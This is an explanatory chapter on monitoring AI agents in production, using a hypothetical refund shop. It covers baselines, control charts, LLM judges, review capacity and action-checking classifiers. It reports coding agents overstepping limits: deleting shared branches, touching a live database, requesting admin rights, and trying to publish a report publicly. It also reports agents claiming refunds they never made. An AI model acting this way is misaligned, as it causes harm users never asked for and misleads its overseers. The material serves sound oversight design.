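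Wang and colleagues classify this detector as working on finished runs. Stopping a loop while it is still costing money requires a hard limit, such as 40 steps or a dollar's worth of tokens per run. A kettle refund takes eight records, so a limit of 40 would leave plenty of room for difficult requests. Developers can also look for loops before release. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes a program that scans an agent's source code for paths that could repeat costly actions without an effective stop, including retries after errors and handoffs between agents.

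### Baselines and control limits

Many faults have no rule because nobody foresaw them. To find these, the shop needs a baseline of each agent's normal behavior. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends building it from two to four weeks of data per agent. It also warns against measuring only speed and errors, since subtle changes tend to appear first in which tools the agent chooses, how many steps it takes and how often it hands a case to a person.

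| Measure | Change worth investigating | What might explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | More runs call the refund tool | A changed instruction, as in Fault A |
| Run length | More steps per run | A loop, or a tool that returns poor data |
| Cost | More tokens with the same number of steps | Longer instructions or longer conversations |
| Escalation | Fewer runs go to a person | The agent has started deciding cases it should pass on |
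| Success | Fewer runs end with the request resolved | A broken tool, or a new kind of request |

A control limit marks how far a measure may move before someone investigates. The method comes from factory quality control, and Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, apply it to agents:

limits = μ ± kσ

Here μ is the average in the baseline period, σ is the standard deviation (the typical distance from that average), and k sets how sensitive the monitor is. A common choice is k = 3. If the measure follows the bell-shaped normal distribution, it will fall outside those limits by chance on about one day in 370. A shop that watches twenty such independent measures would get a false alarm roughly every 19 days.

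Some measures, such as cost and run length, don't follow a bell curve. Most runs cost a few cents and a handful cost dollars, so one expensive run can distort the day's average. For these measures, the shop could instead count the runs that exceed a high threshold, such as the value that only 1% of baseline runs exceeded, and set control limits on that count.

### How soon Fault A becomes visible

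Fault A raises the refund rate from 4% to 5%. If each run has the same 4% chance of ending in a refund, independently of the others, then n runs give an average of np refunds with a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). For a normal day:

√(10,000 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 20

A limit set three standard deviations above the normal 400 refunds a day is about 459. Fault A produces 500 refunds on an average day, five standard deviations above normal, and would cross the limit on about 97% of days.

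An hour of logs is too short to detect fault A reliably. About 417 runs arrive in an hour and normally lead to 17 refunds, with a standard deviation of 4. Fault A adds four refunds, which is within ordinary variation. The upper limit is about 29, and the faulty agent would reach it in only one hour out of twenty.

The shop can work out how many runs it needs by setting the expected number of extra refunds equal to three standard deviations:

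0.01n = 3√(0.04 × 0.96 × n)

n = 9 × 0.0384 / 0.0001 ≈ 3,460

At full traffic, 3,460 runs take 8.3 hours and give the shop only about an even chance of an alert, because the actual count will fall below its expected value about half the time. For a 90% chance, it needs about 7,500 runs, or 18 hours. Halving the size of the shift quadruples the number of runs needed, so a rise from 4% to 4.5% would take 33 hours for an even chance of an alert.

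Suppose the shop had first released the changed instruction to 1% of its traffic. The new version would handle 100 runs a day, so 3,460 runs would take 35 days. By then the shop would have paid about 35 unjustified refunds, worth roughly $2,100, the same as in 8.3 hours at full traffic. A small release therefore doesn't reduce the money lost before a small shift is detected, but it does limit the loss from a large fault. If the new instruction led to refunds in 40% of runs, the shop would see about 40 refunds in the first 100 runs instead of the usual four, and would lose about $2,200 that day instead of the $216,000 it would lose at full traffic.

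### Adding up small differences

A daily limit treats each day separately, so it is slow to reveal a small but lasting change. If the refund rate rises to 4.2%, the shop pays an extra 20 refunds, or $1,200, a day. The count would cross the limit of 459 on about 3% of days, so the shop would wait more than a month on average for the first alert.

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, carries the evidence forward from one day to the next. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of ways to detect failing medical systems, recommends it for subtle, gradual changes. E. S. Page proposed the method in 1954, and *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) gives the usual formula:

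Uᵢ = max(0, Uᵢ₋₁ + Xᵢ − μ₀ − K)

Xᵢ is today's count, μ₀ is the normal average and K is an allowance for ordinary variation. The monitor raises an alert when the sum, U, passes a threshold, H. The shop could set K at half a standard deviation, or 10 refunds, and H at five standard deviations, or 100 refunds. On a normal day the sum tends to shrink by 10, and it can't go below zero. At a refund rate of 4.2%, the sum grows by 10 a day on average and reaches 100 after about ten days. With those settings, chance alone would cause an alert about once in two and a half years.

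Under Fault A, the sum would grow by about 90 a day and usually pass the threshold on the second day. The ordinary daily limit would probably have raised an alert on the first day. The two checks need little enough computation to run together.

### What upsets these calculations

All these figures assume that runs are independent and that every day is alike, but neither is quite true of a shop. If a supplier ships a bad batch of kettles, 60 customers may ask for refunds on the same day and push the count to 460, even though nothing is wrong with the agent. One annoyed customer may start five conversations. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that an interaction with a language model can depend on the ones before it, so a monitor may need to test for a change in how the agent responds given what came before.

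Even small day-to-day changes in the true refund rate can make a fault much harder to detect. Suppose weather, promotions and deliveries make the rate vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, or 30 refunds on 10,000 runs. Combined with the original 20, this gives a standard deviation of √(20² + 30²), or about 36. The upper limit rises from 459 to about 507, and Fault A, at 500 refunds, would cross it on fewer than half of all days.

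The shop should therefore calculate the standard deviation from its own daily counts and use the formula only as a lower bound. If Mondays are always busy, it should use the refund rate instead of the count, and compare Mondays with earlier Mondays. Four weeks of data contain only four Mondays, so these limits will be rough at first. A staged release avoids much of this problem, because the old and new versions handle requests on the same day and a bad batch of kettles affects both equally.

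### Sampling runs to find Fault B

Control limits won't reveal Fault B's ten faulty runs a day. If no rule covers the error, someone has to read one of those runs. Suppose a reviewer reads a random 1% of runs, which is 100 a day and, at three minutes each, five hours' work. The chance that at least one of them is faulty is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10%

Over 30 days the reviewer reads 3,000 runs, and the chance rises to 95%. By then the agent has changed about 300 addresses wrongly. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises the error when it appears.

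Risk-based sampling concentrates on runs where an error is more likely or would do more harm. Suppose 500 runs a day include an address change. If the reviewer draws the whole sample of 100 runs from those 500, the chance of finding at least one faulty run on the first day rises to about 90%, and the review still takes five hours.

Advani's tests on customer-service runs suggest that a program can pick out risky runs even without such an obvious category. Advani trained a classifier on the words and word pairs in agents' messages to recognise false successes, such as refunds announced but never made. The 10% of runs with the highest scores contained 72% of the false successes (95% confidence interval 63% to 80%), compared with about 10% expected in a random tenth. The top 5% contained 51%.

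However, the classifier learned from labelled examples, and it worked much less well on a different kind of task. When Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, it gave a false success a higher score than a true success only about 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Training with 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised this to roughly 80%, but a shop that has never noticed Fault B has no labelled examples of it to provide.

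Risk-based sampling also depends on someone's judgment of where the risk lies. If the agent's serious errors were in its emails, a sample of address changes might contain none of them. Random sampling covers every kind of run and gives an unbiased estimate of how common a fault is. The shop could have the reviewer check 80 address-change runs a day and 20 runs chosen at random from all traffic. The chance of finding Fault B on the first day would still be about 83%.

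Once a reviewer finds one wrong address, the shop can write a fixed rule that compares the customer in the conversation with the owner of the changed account. The rule would flag all ten faulty runs every day, and the shop could apply it to the stored log to find the earlier ones.

### Detectors trained on past runs

Several research groups have tried to replace hand-written rules and separate baselines with a single model that learns what normal runs look like. These models score high, but their scores depend heavily on where the test faults came from.

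Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, collected runs from a stock-market assistant and a research-writing assistant. They varied the questions, instructions and underlying models, and let errors arise naturally rather than planting faults. They described each run with 16 features, including its tokens, timings, and numbers of steps and tools.

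XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, learned from runs labelled normal or faulty. It classified 98% of the stock-market runs and 95% of the writing runs correctly. SVDD, which learns a boundary around normal runs and flags whatever falls outside it, classified 96% and 90% correctly. SVDD is more practical for a deployer because normal runs are easier to collect than labelled faults.

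Two aspects of the test make the task easier than it would be in the shop. More than 60% of the runs were faulty, so a program that called every run faulty would be right more than 60% of the time. The labelling rule also counted a run as faulty if any agent or tool appeared in it more than once, and the numbers of tools and steps were among the most useful features, so the detectors may largely have relearned the labelling rule. The counts given for the stock-market data are also inconsistent, since 1,804 normal and 2,921 faulty runs make 4,725, not the stated 4,275. Both detectors missed some short runs in which the agent took the wrong path without repeating a step or causing an error.

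*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) tests a fault detector on planted faults. The detector learned from 5,752 sound plans, each a sequence of steps for a stated task. One part checks whether the plan fits the task. The other compresses the sequence and tries to rebuild it, and a poor reconstruction suggests that the steps don't belong together. For the tests, GPT-5 inserted one to three wrong steps into sound plans. For example, it put a search for new apps to download in the middle of a request about a phone contract. The detector achieved F1 scores of 0.88 and 0.94 on two test sets of this kind. Its score fell with plan length, from 0.96 for plans of two to five steps to 0.87 for those with more than ten.

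Trajectory Guard also identified 86% of 3,802 faulty runs from a security test and 92% of 184 recorded failures of multi-agent systems. Those two sets contained no normal runs, so the results don't measure how often the detector raises a false alarm, and a program that flagged everything would have scored 100%. A step that somebody inserts because it doesn't belong is also likely to be easier to spot than a natural mistake, which often looks reasonable. Under Fault A, the sequence of steps would be normal.

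*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) later tested how much such detectors add to very simple measures. It used 660 airline and retail runs, with success determined by the final state of the database. Each method was scored by AUROC, the chance that the method ranks a failed run above a successful one. Counting the steps in a run scored 0.716. The study's own version of George and colleagues' loop detector scored 0.670, partly because most of these agents failed by giving up early, which involves no repetition.

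Even the step count didn't reliably predict failure. In the airline tasks, longer runs were more likely to have failed, but in the retail tasks, failed runs were slightly shorter, if anything. A limit on run length that works for one agent may be useless or counterproductive for another.

The best single method, at 0.787, measured how far the model's internal activity lay from its activity in successful runs. A deployer that reaches its model through a provider's interface usually can't see that activity, but it may not always need to. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) predicted failures of web-browsing agents from their visible actions, and matched or beat a method based on the model's own uncertainty in all eight settings compared. But its method detected only about 44% of failures when allowed to stop a fifth of sound runs by mistake.

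When faults are rare, false alarms outnumber real ones. If 1% of runs fail and a detector flags 10% of the successful runs, Naagarajan and Streif calculate that only 6% of alerts would be correct. They recommend using the detector's scores to choose which runs people read first, much as in risk-based sampling. They also found that a detector needs recalibrating for each new domain and whenever the agent changes.

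### Slow drift, bad baselines and harmless change

Normal behaviour changes over time, so a deployer has to decide how often to update the baseline. AWS recommends a rolling baseline based on the most recent period, weekly for an agent that changes often and monthly or longer for a stable one. If the shop never updated its baseline, ordinary growth and new products would eventually put every day outside the limits.

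But a rolling baseline can hide a gradual fault, because the baseline rises with it. Suppose refunds rise by two a day until, after 50 days, the rate has reached 5%. Each day's count would be expected to exceed the average of the previous seven days by only eight refunds, far below the 60 needed for an alert. Any alert would look like chance. With a fixed baseline of 400, the count would reach the alert limit after about 30 days. By day 50 the shop would have paid about 2,550 extra refunds, worth $153,000.

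Helm and colleagues produced both problems in a simulation of five agents that exchanged information as the facts changed. Fixed limits raised repeated alarms over ordinary learning. Limits based on the previous 200 steps avoided this and worked well when one agent switched within ten steps to giving useless answers most of the time. But when the same change took 800 steps, the limits moved with it, and the system stayed mostly within them while the other agents' accuracy gradually fell. Helm and colleagues suspect, but haven't proved, that this trade-off applies to every monitor.

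The shop can reduce the problem by keeping both a rolling baseline for sudden faults and a fixed one for slow drift. A person should read a sample of recent runs before approving any change to the fixed baseline, because otherwise it would be easy to silence an alert by updating the baseline.

Neither baseline helps if the fault was there from the start. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) studied how models' reasoning worsens as a conversation grows. The decline began with the first turn, so the data that defined normal behaviour already contained it. In one test of detectors on such data, with thresholds set to give false alarms in 5% of cases, the best setting raised an alarm after the change in only 6.7%. If Fault A had been in the shop's instructions since launch, the baseline would be 500 refunds a day and no day would look unusual. To notice the fault,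 the shop would need a reference from outside the agent's history, such as the refund rate when its staff handled the same requests, or a sample of refunds checked against the policy.

The opposite mistake is to treat a legitimate change as a fault. Suppose the shop starts selling clothes, which customers return more often. If clothing accounts for an eighth of requests and 12% of those end in a refund, the overall refund rate rises from 4% to 5%, exactly as it does under Fault A. Staff can tell the two cases apart by tracking each product separately, because the kettle rate stays at 4% if clothes are the cause but would probably rise with the others if an instruction had changed. AWS also advises showing software releases and configuration changes on the same charts as the measures. Staff can then see whether an increase began within an hour of a new instruction or on the day the clothes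 went on sale, and respond accordingly.

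## Using language models and human reviewers to read logs

Each wrong address change under Fault B is a valid tool call. It is wrong only because a different customer asked for it, so finding the first one requires a reader who understands the conversation.

Coding agents have faults of this kind too. Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its agent took initiative the user hadn't intended. In one, the agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository. In another, it tried to run a migration, which changes how data is stored, on a live database. Either action could have been right if the user had asked for it.

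A deployer can have another language model compare each run with the user's request. Researchers call a model in this role a judge.

### Setting up a judge

A judge needs a standard to compare the run with. The shop would give it the customer's request, the refund policy, the agent's permissions and the log of the run, with customers' names replaced by codes. The shop would also ask it whether every account the agent touched belongs to this customer, whether the order qualified for a refund, and whether the closing message contains any claim that no tool result supports. If the shop asked only whether the agent did well, the model would have to choose its own standard.

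The model's answer should have a fixed format so that a program can sort it. In *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026), the model writes out its reasoning, then states whether the run is faulty, which step went wrong, what kind of fault it is and how confident it is. The shop should also ask for a quotation from the log with its record number, such as the line showing an address change on account C-902 in a conversation with C-551. A program can check that the quoted words appear in that record, and a reviewer can then go straight to the evidence.

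### What the judge sees, and what it has to check

Mohammadi built a simulated support desk for refunds to test how much it matters which parts of a run the judge is given. A script acted as an agent that made no mistakes, and a program planted one fault in each of 300 copies of its runs. Mohammadi mixed these with 100 clean runs. The same small model, with 14 billion parameters, judged every run twice, once from the request and final reply alone, and once from every step, with instructions to check each one.

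| | Request and reply only | Every step |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty runs flagged | 61% | 86% |
| Clean runs flagged | 33% | 0% |
| Flag rate on faulty runs minus the rate on their clean originals | 16 points | 83 points |

The 61% is misleading. In 200 of the faulty runs, the fault did not change the reply. For example, the agent skipped the eligibility check but still refunded the right amount. The judge that read only the reply could not distinguish these runs from their clean originals. It flagged between 34% and 76% of them, depending on the type of fault, but it flagged the originals just as often. Subtracting the rate on the originals corrects for this.

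A model that sees every step may still miss errors if it isn't told to check the steps. In a later test, Mohammadi showed the model every step but told it to judge only the reply. It caught 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order a second time instead of reading the policy. When told to check each step, it caught all 50.

The step-by-step instructions had a weakness of their own, because the judge rarely compared the reply with the evidence. Mohammadi added one of four invented promises to each of 50 otherwise correct replies. The judge caught all eight replies with an added apology and voucher, but only one of the other 42. One reply it missed claimed that the agent had cancelled a subscription nobody had mentioned. The judge went through all six steps, found them correct and approved the run with a stated confidence of 92%. A separate check of the closing message might help,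 but Mohammadi didn't test one.

A smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, flagged 397 of the 400 runs, but this 99% detection rate is misleading without the model's results on clean runs.

### Reading long runs whole or in pieces

The kettle run has eight records, so a judge can easily read them all at once. Research and coding agents leave much longer logs. For *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) collected 148 traces from such agents. The research traces averaged about 287,000 tokens and the coding traces 617,000. Four people with experience in software engineering and debugging marked 841 errors across the traces.

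Deshpande and colleagues then asked eight models to find each error and name its type. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both right 18% of the time on research traces and 5% on coding traces. Scores fell as traces grew longer, and three models could not process the full coding set.

Newer models did little better when they read whole traces. Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, compared this method with one that gives the model a single step at a time. For each step, the model scores set questions, such as whether the reasoning is sound and whether the tool did its job, and explains each score. Further questions cover the agent's work as a whole. The same model, GPT-5.4, gave these results under both methods:

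| | Research traces | Coding traces |
|---|---|---|
| Reported errors in the right place, whole trace | 29% | 7% |
| Reported errors in the right place, step by step | 82% | 86% |
| Right place and right type, whole trace | 15% | 1% |
| Right place and right type, step by step | 62% | 64% |
| Traces too long to read whole | 6% | 23% |

These figures count only the errors the model reported, so they don't show how many it missed. About 29% of the steps in TRAIL contain an error, so a program that picked steps at random across the benchmark would be right about that often. The F1 score for error types, which does count misses, rose less, from 0.43 to 0.55 on research traces and from 0.50 to 0.70 on coding traces. Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, which has a commercial interest in evaluation tools. They also found inconsistent labels in TRAIL. When an agent made the same malformed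 tool call several times, the annotators sometimes marked the model's step and sometimes the tool's.

Even so, a gap this wide with the same model is good evidence for reading long logs in pieces. Other judges also have trouble with length. On the longest quarter of runs in *AgentProcessBench* (2026), models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate at finding the first error. Finding the faulty step is mainly part of diagnosis, but a monitor that can't do it also can't show a reviewer where to look.

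A judge that reads a log in pieces can miss faults that extend over several steps. In one research trace, questions about each step revealed a malformed tool call and an invented answer, but not the agent's poor searches or its failure to adapt after repeated errors. Questions about the whole run revealed everything except the malformed call. For Fault B, a judge that reads only the address change will find nothing wrong, so each piece has to include the customer's request and identity.

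Another method extracts the relevant fragments of a log and passes only those to the judge. Wang and colleagues describe it in their survey but give no accuracy figures. The method saves tokens but may leave out the passage that matters. If extraction kept the crucial passage in 95% of faulty runs and the judge recognised 90% of those, the method would catch about 86% of faulty runs.

### Why most alerts about rare faults are false

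Only four of TRAIL's 148 traces have no errors, which is too few to measure how often a judge raises a false alarm on a clean run. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) presents a newer benchmark, Traverse, in which 538 of the 1,423 runs are correct. The false alarm rate matters most in the shop because almost every run there is free of Fault B.

Suppose a judge catches 90% of the runs with Fault B and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Of the ten faulty runs a day, it catches nine. It also flags 1% of the 9,990 sound runs, or about 100. The precision is:

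9 / (9 + 100) ≈ 8%

Reviewing the 109 alerts takes nine hours at five minutes each. Catching all ten faulty runs would raise precision only to 9%, while halving the false alarm rate would raise it to 15%. Half the alerts would be correct only if the judge wrongly flagged no more than about one sound run in 1,100.

Proving that a judge is that accurate takes many clean runs. Mohammadi's step-checking judge raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, but the 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate goes up to 3.6%. At that rate, the shop would get 360 false alarms a day. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, the shop would have to test about 3,000 clean runs and get no false alarms.

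Reading a log in pieces can increase false alarms. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of steps, independently, and one flagged step is enough to flag the run, then an eight-step run has a 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7%, chance of a false alarm. At 10,000 runs a day, that is about 770 false alarms. Madvil and colleagues use this any-step rule by default, but point out that a small formatting slip shouldn't count against a whole run. Small errors may be very common. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports at least one error in 67.7% of 2,790 research-agent runs. The judge therefore needs to grade the severity of each error, and only serious errors should produce an alert.

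The simplest improvement for the shop is to give the judge fewer sound runs. If it reads only the 500 runs a day that change an address, it still catches nine faults but raises only about five false alarms. Precision rises to 65%, and review takes 70 minutes. As with risk-based sampling, the judge would miss serious errors in other kinds of run.

### Adding a second reader

If the shop wants to cover all 10,000 runs, it can have a second judge check the first one's alerts. Suppose the second judge keeps 90% of the true alerts and 10% of the false ones. About eight true alerts and ten false ones remain, so precision rises from 8% to 45% and the review takes an hour and a half. The shop now catches 81% of faulty runs instead of 90%, because the second judge discards some true alerts and doesn't check the runs that the first one failed to flag.

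This assumes that the two judges make mistakes independently, but some runs would mislead both. For example, a husband may ask for a change to an order placed from his wife's account, and both judges may mistake this for Fault B. If half of the 100 false alerts were like this and the second judge kept all of them, 55 false alerts would remain instead of ten. Precision would be only 13%, and the review would take more than five hours.

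Asking the same model several times is especially prone to this problem. Mohammadi took the majority of three verdicts per run from the step-checking judge, which tripled the time needed but didn't measurably improve the results. The majority missed 42 invented promises, and all three verdicts missed 32 of those. A different model, or a check based on different evidence, is more likely to correct the first judge. For Fault B, the fixed rule that checks who owns the changed account would be a suitable second check.

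### A model that checks a coding agent's actions

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier that many people use every day. This model checks the coding agent's tool calls before they run and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. The agent then tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking the user to approve actions. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several subscription plans.

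Anthropic describes three cases from its own use. In one, someone asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and it tried to assign a role with full administrative control. In the second, the agent had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. In the third, an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the report on a public site. Anthropic doesn't give a total for confirmed cases.

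It does report that at Gusto, a company that uses the system, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a block, and it calls this evidence that the classifier is useful. But the figure doesn't separate correct blocks from false ones. According to gu-log (2026), a blog that summarises an earlier Anthropic post, a second checking stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% in a test on 10,000 real tool calls. If the 0.4% rate held at Gusto and each session contained 25 calls, false alarms alone would cause blocks in about 10% of sessions.

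The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and approved or refused the agent's actions, without knowing what the study measured. Partway through, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 13.6% of cases, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. This comparison doesn't measure false alarms, and Anthropic ran the study on its own product, but the difference is too large to be chance.

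The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or 5%. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16. Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, barely more than the classifier alone.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This comparison is weaker because a model graded the harm, and people who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

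### How much people can review

In the same experiment, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Outside the experiment, users approve 97% of requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate is reasonable, but people also have little reason to keep reading them.

A reviewer at the shop would have more time and a clearer task than someone interrupted while coding. But at 8% precision, the reviewer would see 11 false alerts for every true one, which could still cause fatigue. The judge would catch nine of the ten faults each day, but if a tired reviewer dismissed half of those nine alerts, the shop would act on only four or five.

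Nine hours of review is already more than one person's working day, and five minutes per alert is realistic only for short runs. TRAIL's annotators needed 30 to 40 minutes per trace. At 35 minutes each, 109 alerts would take 64 hours.

The number of alerts should therefore depend on how many the reviewers have time to read properly. If the shop has two hours of review time a day, it can handle 24 alerts, so it should set the judge's threshold, or limit which runs the judge reads, to produce about that many. Reviewers should see alerts about likely harm first. Showing them the conversation and the changed account before the judge's verdict may also help them form their own opinion. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. This difference suggests that people object when a question calls for a real decision, though plans may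 simply contain more to disagree with.

### Measuring the faults that nobody flagged

Reviewing alerts shows how many are false, but to find missed faults, someone has to read runs that the judge passed. With Fault B, about 9,890 runs a day pass, and one of them is faulty. A reviewer who reads 100 of them a day would find a missed fault about once every 99 days. After a month without finding any, the shop could say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about ten faulty runs a day get past the judge, so the judge could still be missing as many faults as it catches.

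Auditing the address changes alone works much better. The judge passes about 486 address changes a day, including the one faulty change it misses. A reviewer who reads 100 of them at random has about a one-in-five chance of finding that day's fault, and would find about six faults in a month. Dividing six by the chance of selection gives an estimate of about 30 missed faults for the month. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends random audits with known selection probabilities for this reason. It also argues that a judge's error rates can depend on the runs it reads, so a rate measured on one agent may not hold for another. This argument is mathematical and has not yet been tested on real agents. Still, the shop should measure its judge's error rates again after any major change to the refund agent.

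Planted test cases give faster results. The shop can copy the logs of 200 runs in which the agent correctly changed an address, then edit each copy so that the agent appears to have changed another customer's account. Editing the copies doesn't affect any real address. If the judge flags 180 of the edited copies, its detection rate is 90%, give or take four percentage points. If it also flags only two of the 200 originals, very little of that rate comes from indiscriminate flagging. The shop can also mix a few edited copies into the reviewers' alerts to check whether the reviewers are still paying attention.

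The result holds only for faults that resemble the planted ones. Mohammadi's step-checking judge caught 44 of 50 runs in which the program had made the agent stop too early. When a language model acted as the agent instead, automatic checks found 13 faulty runs among 60. The agent had stopped too early in all 13, but the judge flagged only six. In the seven it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then replied as if it had solved the problem, which it never did in the runs with planted faults. The shop should add every real fault it finds to its test cases.

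Overall agreement between a judge and another check is a poor measure of accuracy when one answer is rare. In *AgentLTL* (2026), a judge and a fixed rule both assessed whether the log supported each agent's answer. They agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 runs. But the judge found support in only 6.4% of all runs and the rule in 20.9%, so two unrelated checks with those rates would have agreed about 75% of the time. For Fault B, a judge that never flagged anything would agree with a perfect reviewer on 99.9% of runs.

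### Checking before or after the action, and what it costs

A judge that reads finished runs can report a wrong refund but can't prevent it. Wang and colleagues compare nine anomaly-detection methods and mark four as able to work while the agent is running. One of the four checks each proposed tool call against the user's request and the conversation so far.

Predicting failure from a partial log may be nearly as accurate as predicting it from a complete one. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for doing both, including language models and simpler detectors. Even the best methods were weak on customer-service runs, with an AUROC of 0.645 for partial logs and 0.665 for complete ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On coding runs, the best AUROC was 0.818 for partial logs and 0.850 for complete ones.

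A false alarm affects customers more directly when the check runs before the agent acts. If the shop checked every run this way and wrongly flagged 1%, about 100 customers a day would wait for a person to release their request. Checking only address changes would delay about five. The check also adds time. Mohammadi's 14-billion-parameter judge took about ten seconds per run on one workstation. A customer might accept that wait before a refund but not before every lookup. At that speed, one workstation would take 29 hours to check a day's 10,000 runs, so the shop would need two.

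If the shop pays a provider instead, the cost depends mainly on how much text the judge reads. Suppose a run and the policy total 5,000 tokens and the provider charges $2 per million. Reading each run once would cost one cent per run, or $100 a day. Reading each run in eight pieces, each with the request and the relevant policy, might take 24,000 tokens per run and cost about $480 a day. Nine hours of human review at $30 an hour would add $270. An average research trace from TRAIL would cost 57 cents to read once.

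It makes sense for the shop to check large refunds before paying them, because the money may be hard to recover. An address change does no harm until a parcel leaves, so a judge can read those runs within the hour and leave time to correct mistakes. The remaining runs can wait for a nightly check of a sample. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems, and a shop that follows this advice should keep those reviews few enough for someone to read each one.

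## Finding out what went wrong after an alert

An alert is only a sign that something may be wrong. The shop then has to confirm the fault, find every run it affected, locate the first wrong step and decide where the cause lies. If the possible harm is serious, the shop should contain it before doing any of this. Otherwise it helps to keep to that order, because an engineer who starts with the cause may spend a day investigating the agent for a rise in refunds that was caused by a bad batch of kettles.

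### Confirming the alert

Suppose the daily count reaches 500 refunds and crosses its limit. Comparing the log with the payment company's records rules out a recording error. A reviewer can then read 20 randomly chosen refunds from that day, which takes about 100 minutes. Under Fault A, one refund in five is unjustified, so the chance that all 20 are justified is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. If the reviewer finds nothing wrong, the rise probably has a harmless cause.

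The reviewer has to judge refunds by the shop's own refund policy, not the agent's instructions, because under Fault A an unjustified refund may follow the instructions perfectly.

### Finding every affected run

The time of the alert is when somebody noticed the fault, which may be long after it began. For Fault B, the shop can run its account-ownership rule over the stored log, and the date of the earliest match points to the change that caused the errors. No rule picks out Fault A's bad refunds, but the version fields in each record can show what they have in common. Suppose the shop made three changes in one week:

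| Day | Instructions | Refund tool | Model that answered | Refunds in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 30 | Version 26 | 2.0 | model-x-2026-06-02 | 402 |
| October 1 | Version 26 | 2.0 | model-x-2026-08-14 | 391 |
| October 2 | Version 26 | 2.1 | model-x-2026-08-14 | 407 |
| October 3 | Version 27 | 2.1 | model-x-2026-08-14 | 505 |

The new model and the new tool made no visible difference. Refunds rose by 98 on the day the instructions changed. The difference between two such days has a standard deviation of about 29, so the rise was more than three standard deviations. An engineer can now compare the two versions of the instructions line by line. If several lines changed, the engineer can remove them one at a time to find which one matters, as Anthropic did with its coding agent.

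This works only because the shop released the changes on different days. If it had released the new tool and the new instructions together, it could not have used the log to separate their effects. It would have had to split its traffic between the old and new instructions while keeping the tool the same. It would have needed about 7,700 runs of each for even a 50% chance that the difference exceeded three standard deviations. That would have taken a day and a half, during which the faulty version would have paid about 77 more unjustified refunds, so releasing one change at a time is cheaper.

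The hash of version 27 also identifies the affected runs. After three days it appears in 30,000 runs. About 1,500 of them ended in a refund, and about 300 of those refunds were unjustified. Reading all 1,500 runs would take 125 hours, so the shop might start with those in which the agent's stated reasoning relies on the added line.

### Placing the first wrong step

A fault often begins at an earlier step than the one where it becomes visible. For example, an agent might refund a kettle that arrived 45 days ago when the policy allows refunds only within 30 days. The wrong payment appears at step 5 of the run, but the payment tool did what the agent requested, so an investigator has to work out why the agent requested it.

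| Where the cause lies | What the log of this refund would contain |
|---|---|
| Model | Correct instructions and the correct delivery date, followed by a decision that ignores them |
| Instructions | A line that allows refunds after 30 days |
| Tool | A delivery date that differs from the one in the order database |
| Data | A wrong delivery date that the database and the tool result share |
| Permissions | A rule that let the agent pay a refund that should have needed approval |
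| User request | A customer's claim that the kettle came last week, which the agent accepted without looking up the order |

A failed run may have more than one cause. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and found a second, independent fault in 34 of them. The most common original errors were wrong decisions made with adequate information (42%). Another 26% were fabrications, such as a result for a lookup the agent never made.

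At the median, the first error came 18% of the way through the run and took another 67% of the run to become visible in the output. In a 33-step run, that means an error at about step 6 that became visible at about step 28. An investigator who reads back only a few steps from the visible failure will often stop before reaching the first error.

In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. It is therefore useful to read a failed run from the beginning and look for the first tool result that contradicts what the agent later concludes.

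These figures come from annotations by Claude, a language model. Wang, Wen and colleagues report no check of how far human annotators would agree with them, but they did compare 88 of Claude's answers with existing human labels for the decisive step. The two were within one step of each other in 59% of runs, and Claude placed the error earlier in 37 runs. Some of the difference arises because the human annotators marked the step whose correction would have prevented the failure, while Claude marked the earliest error that led to it.

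### Searching the log and building a graph of causes

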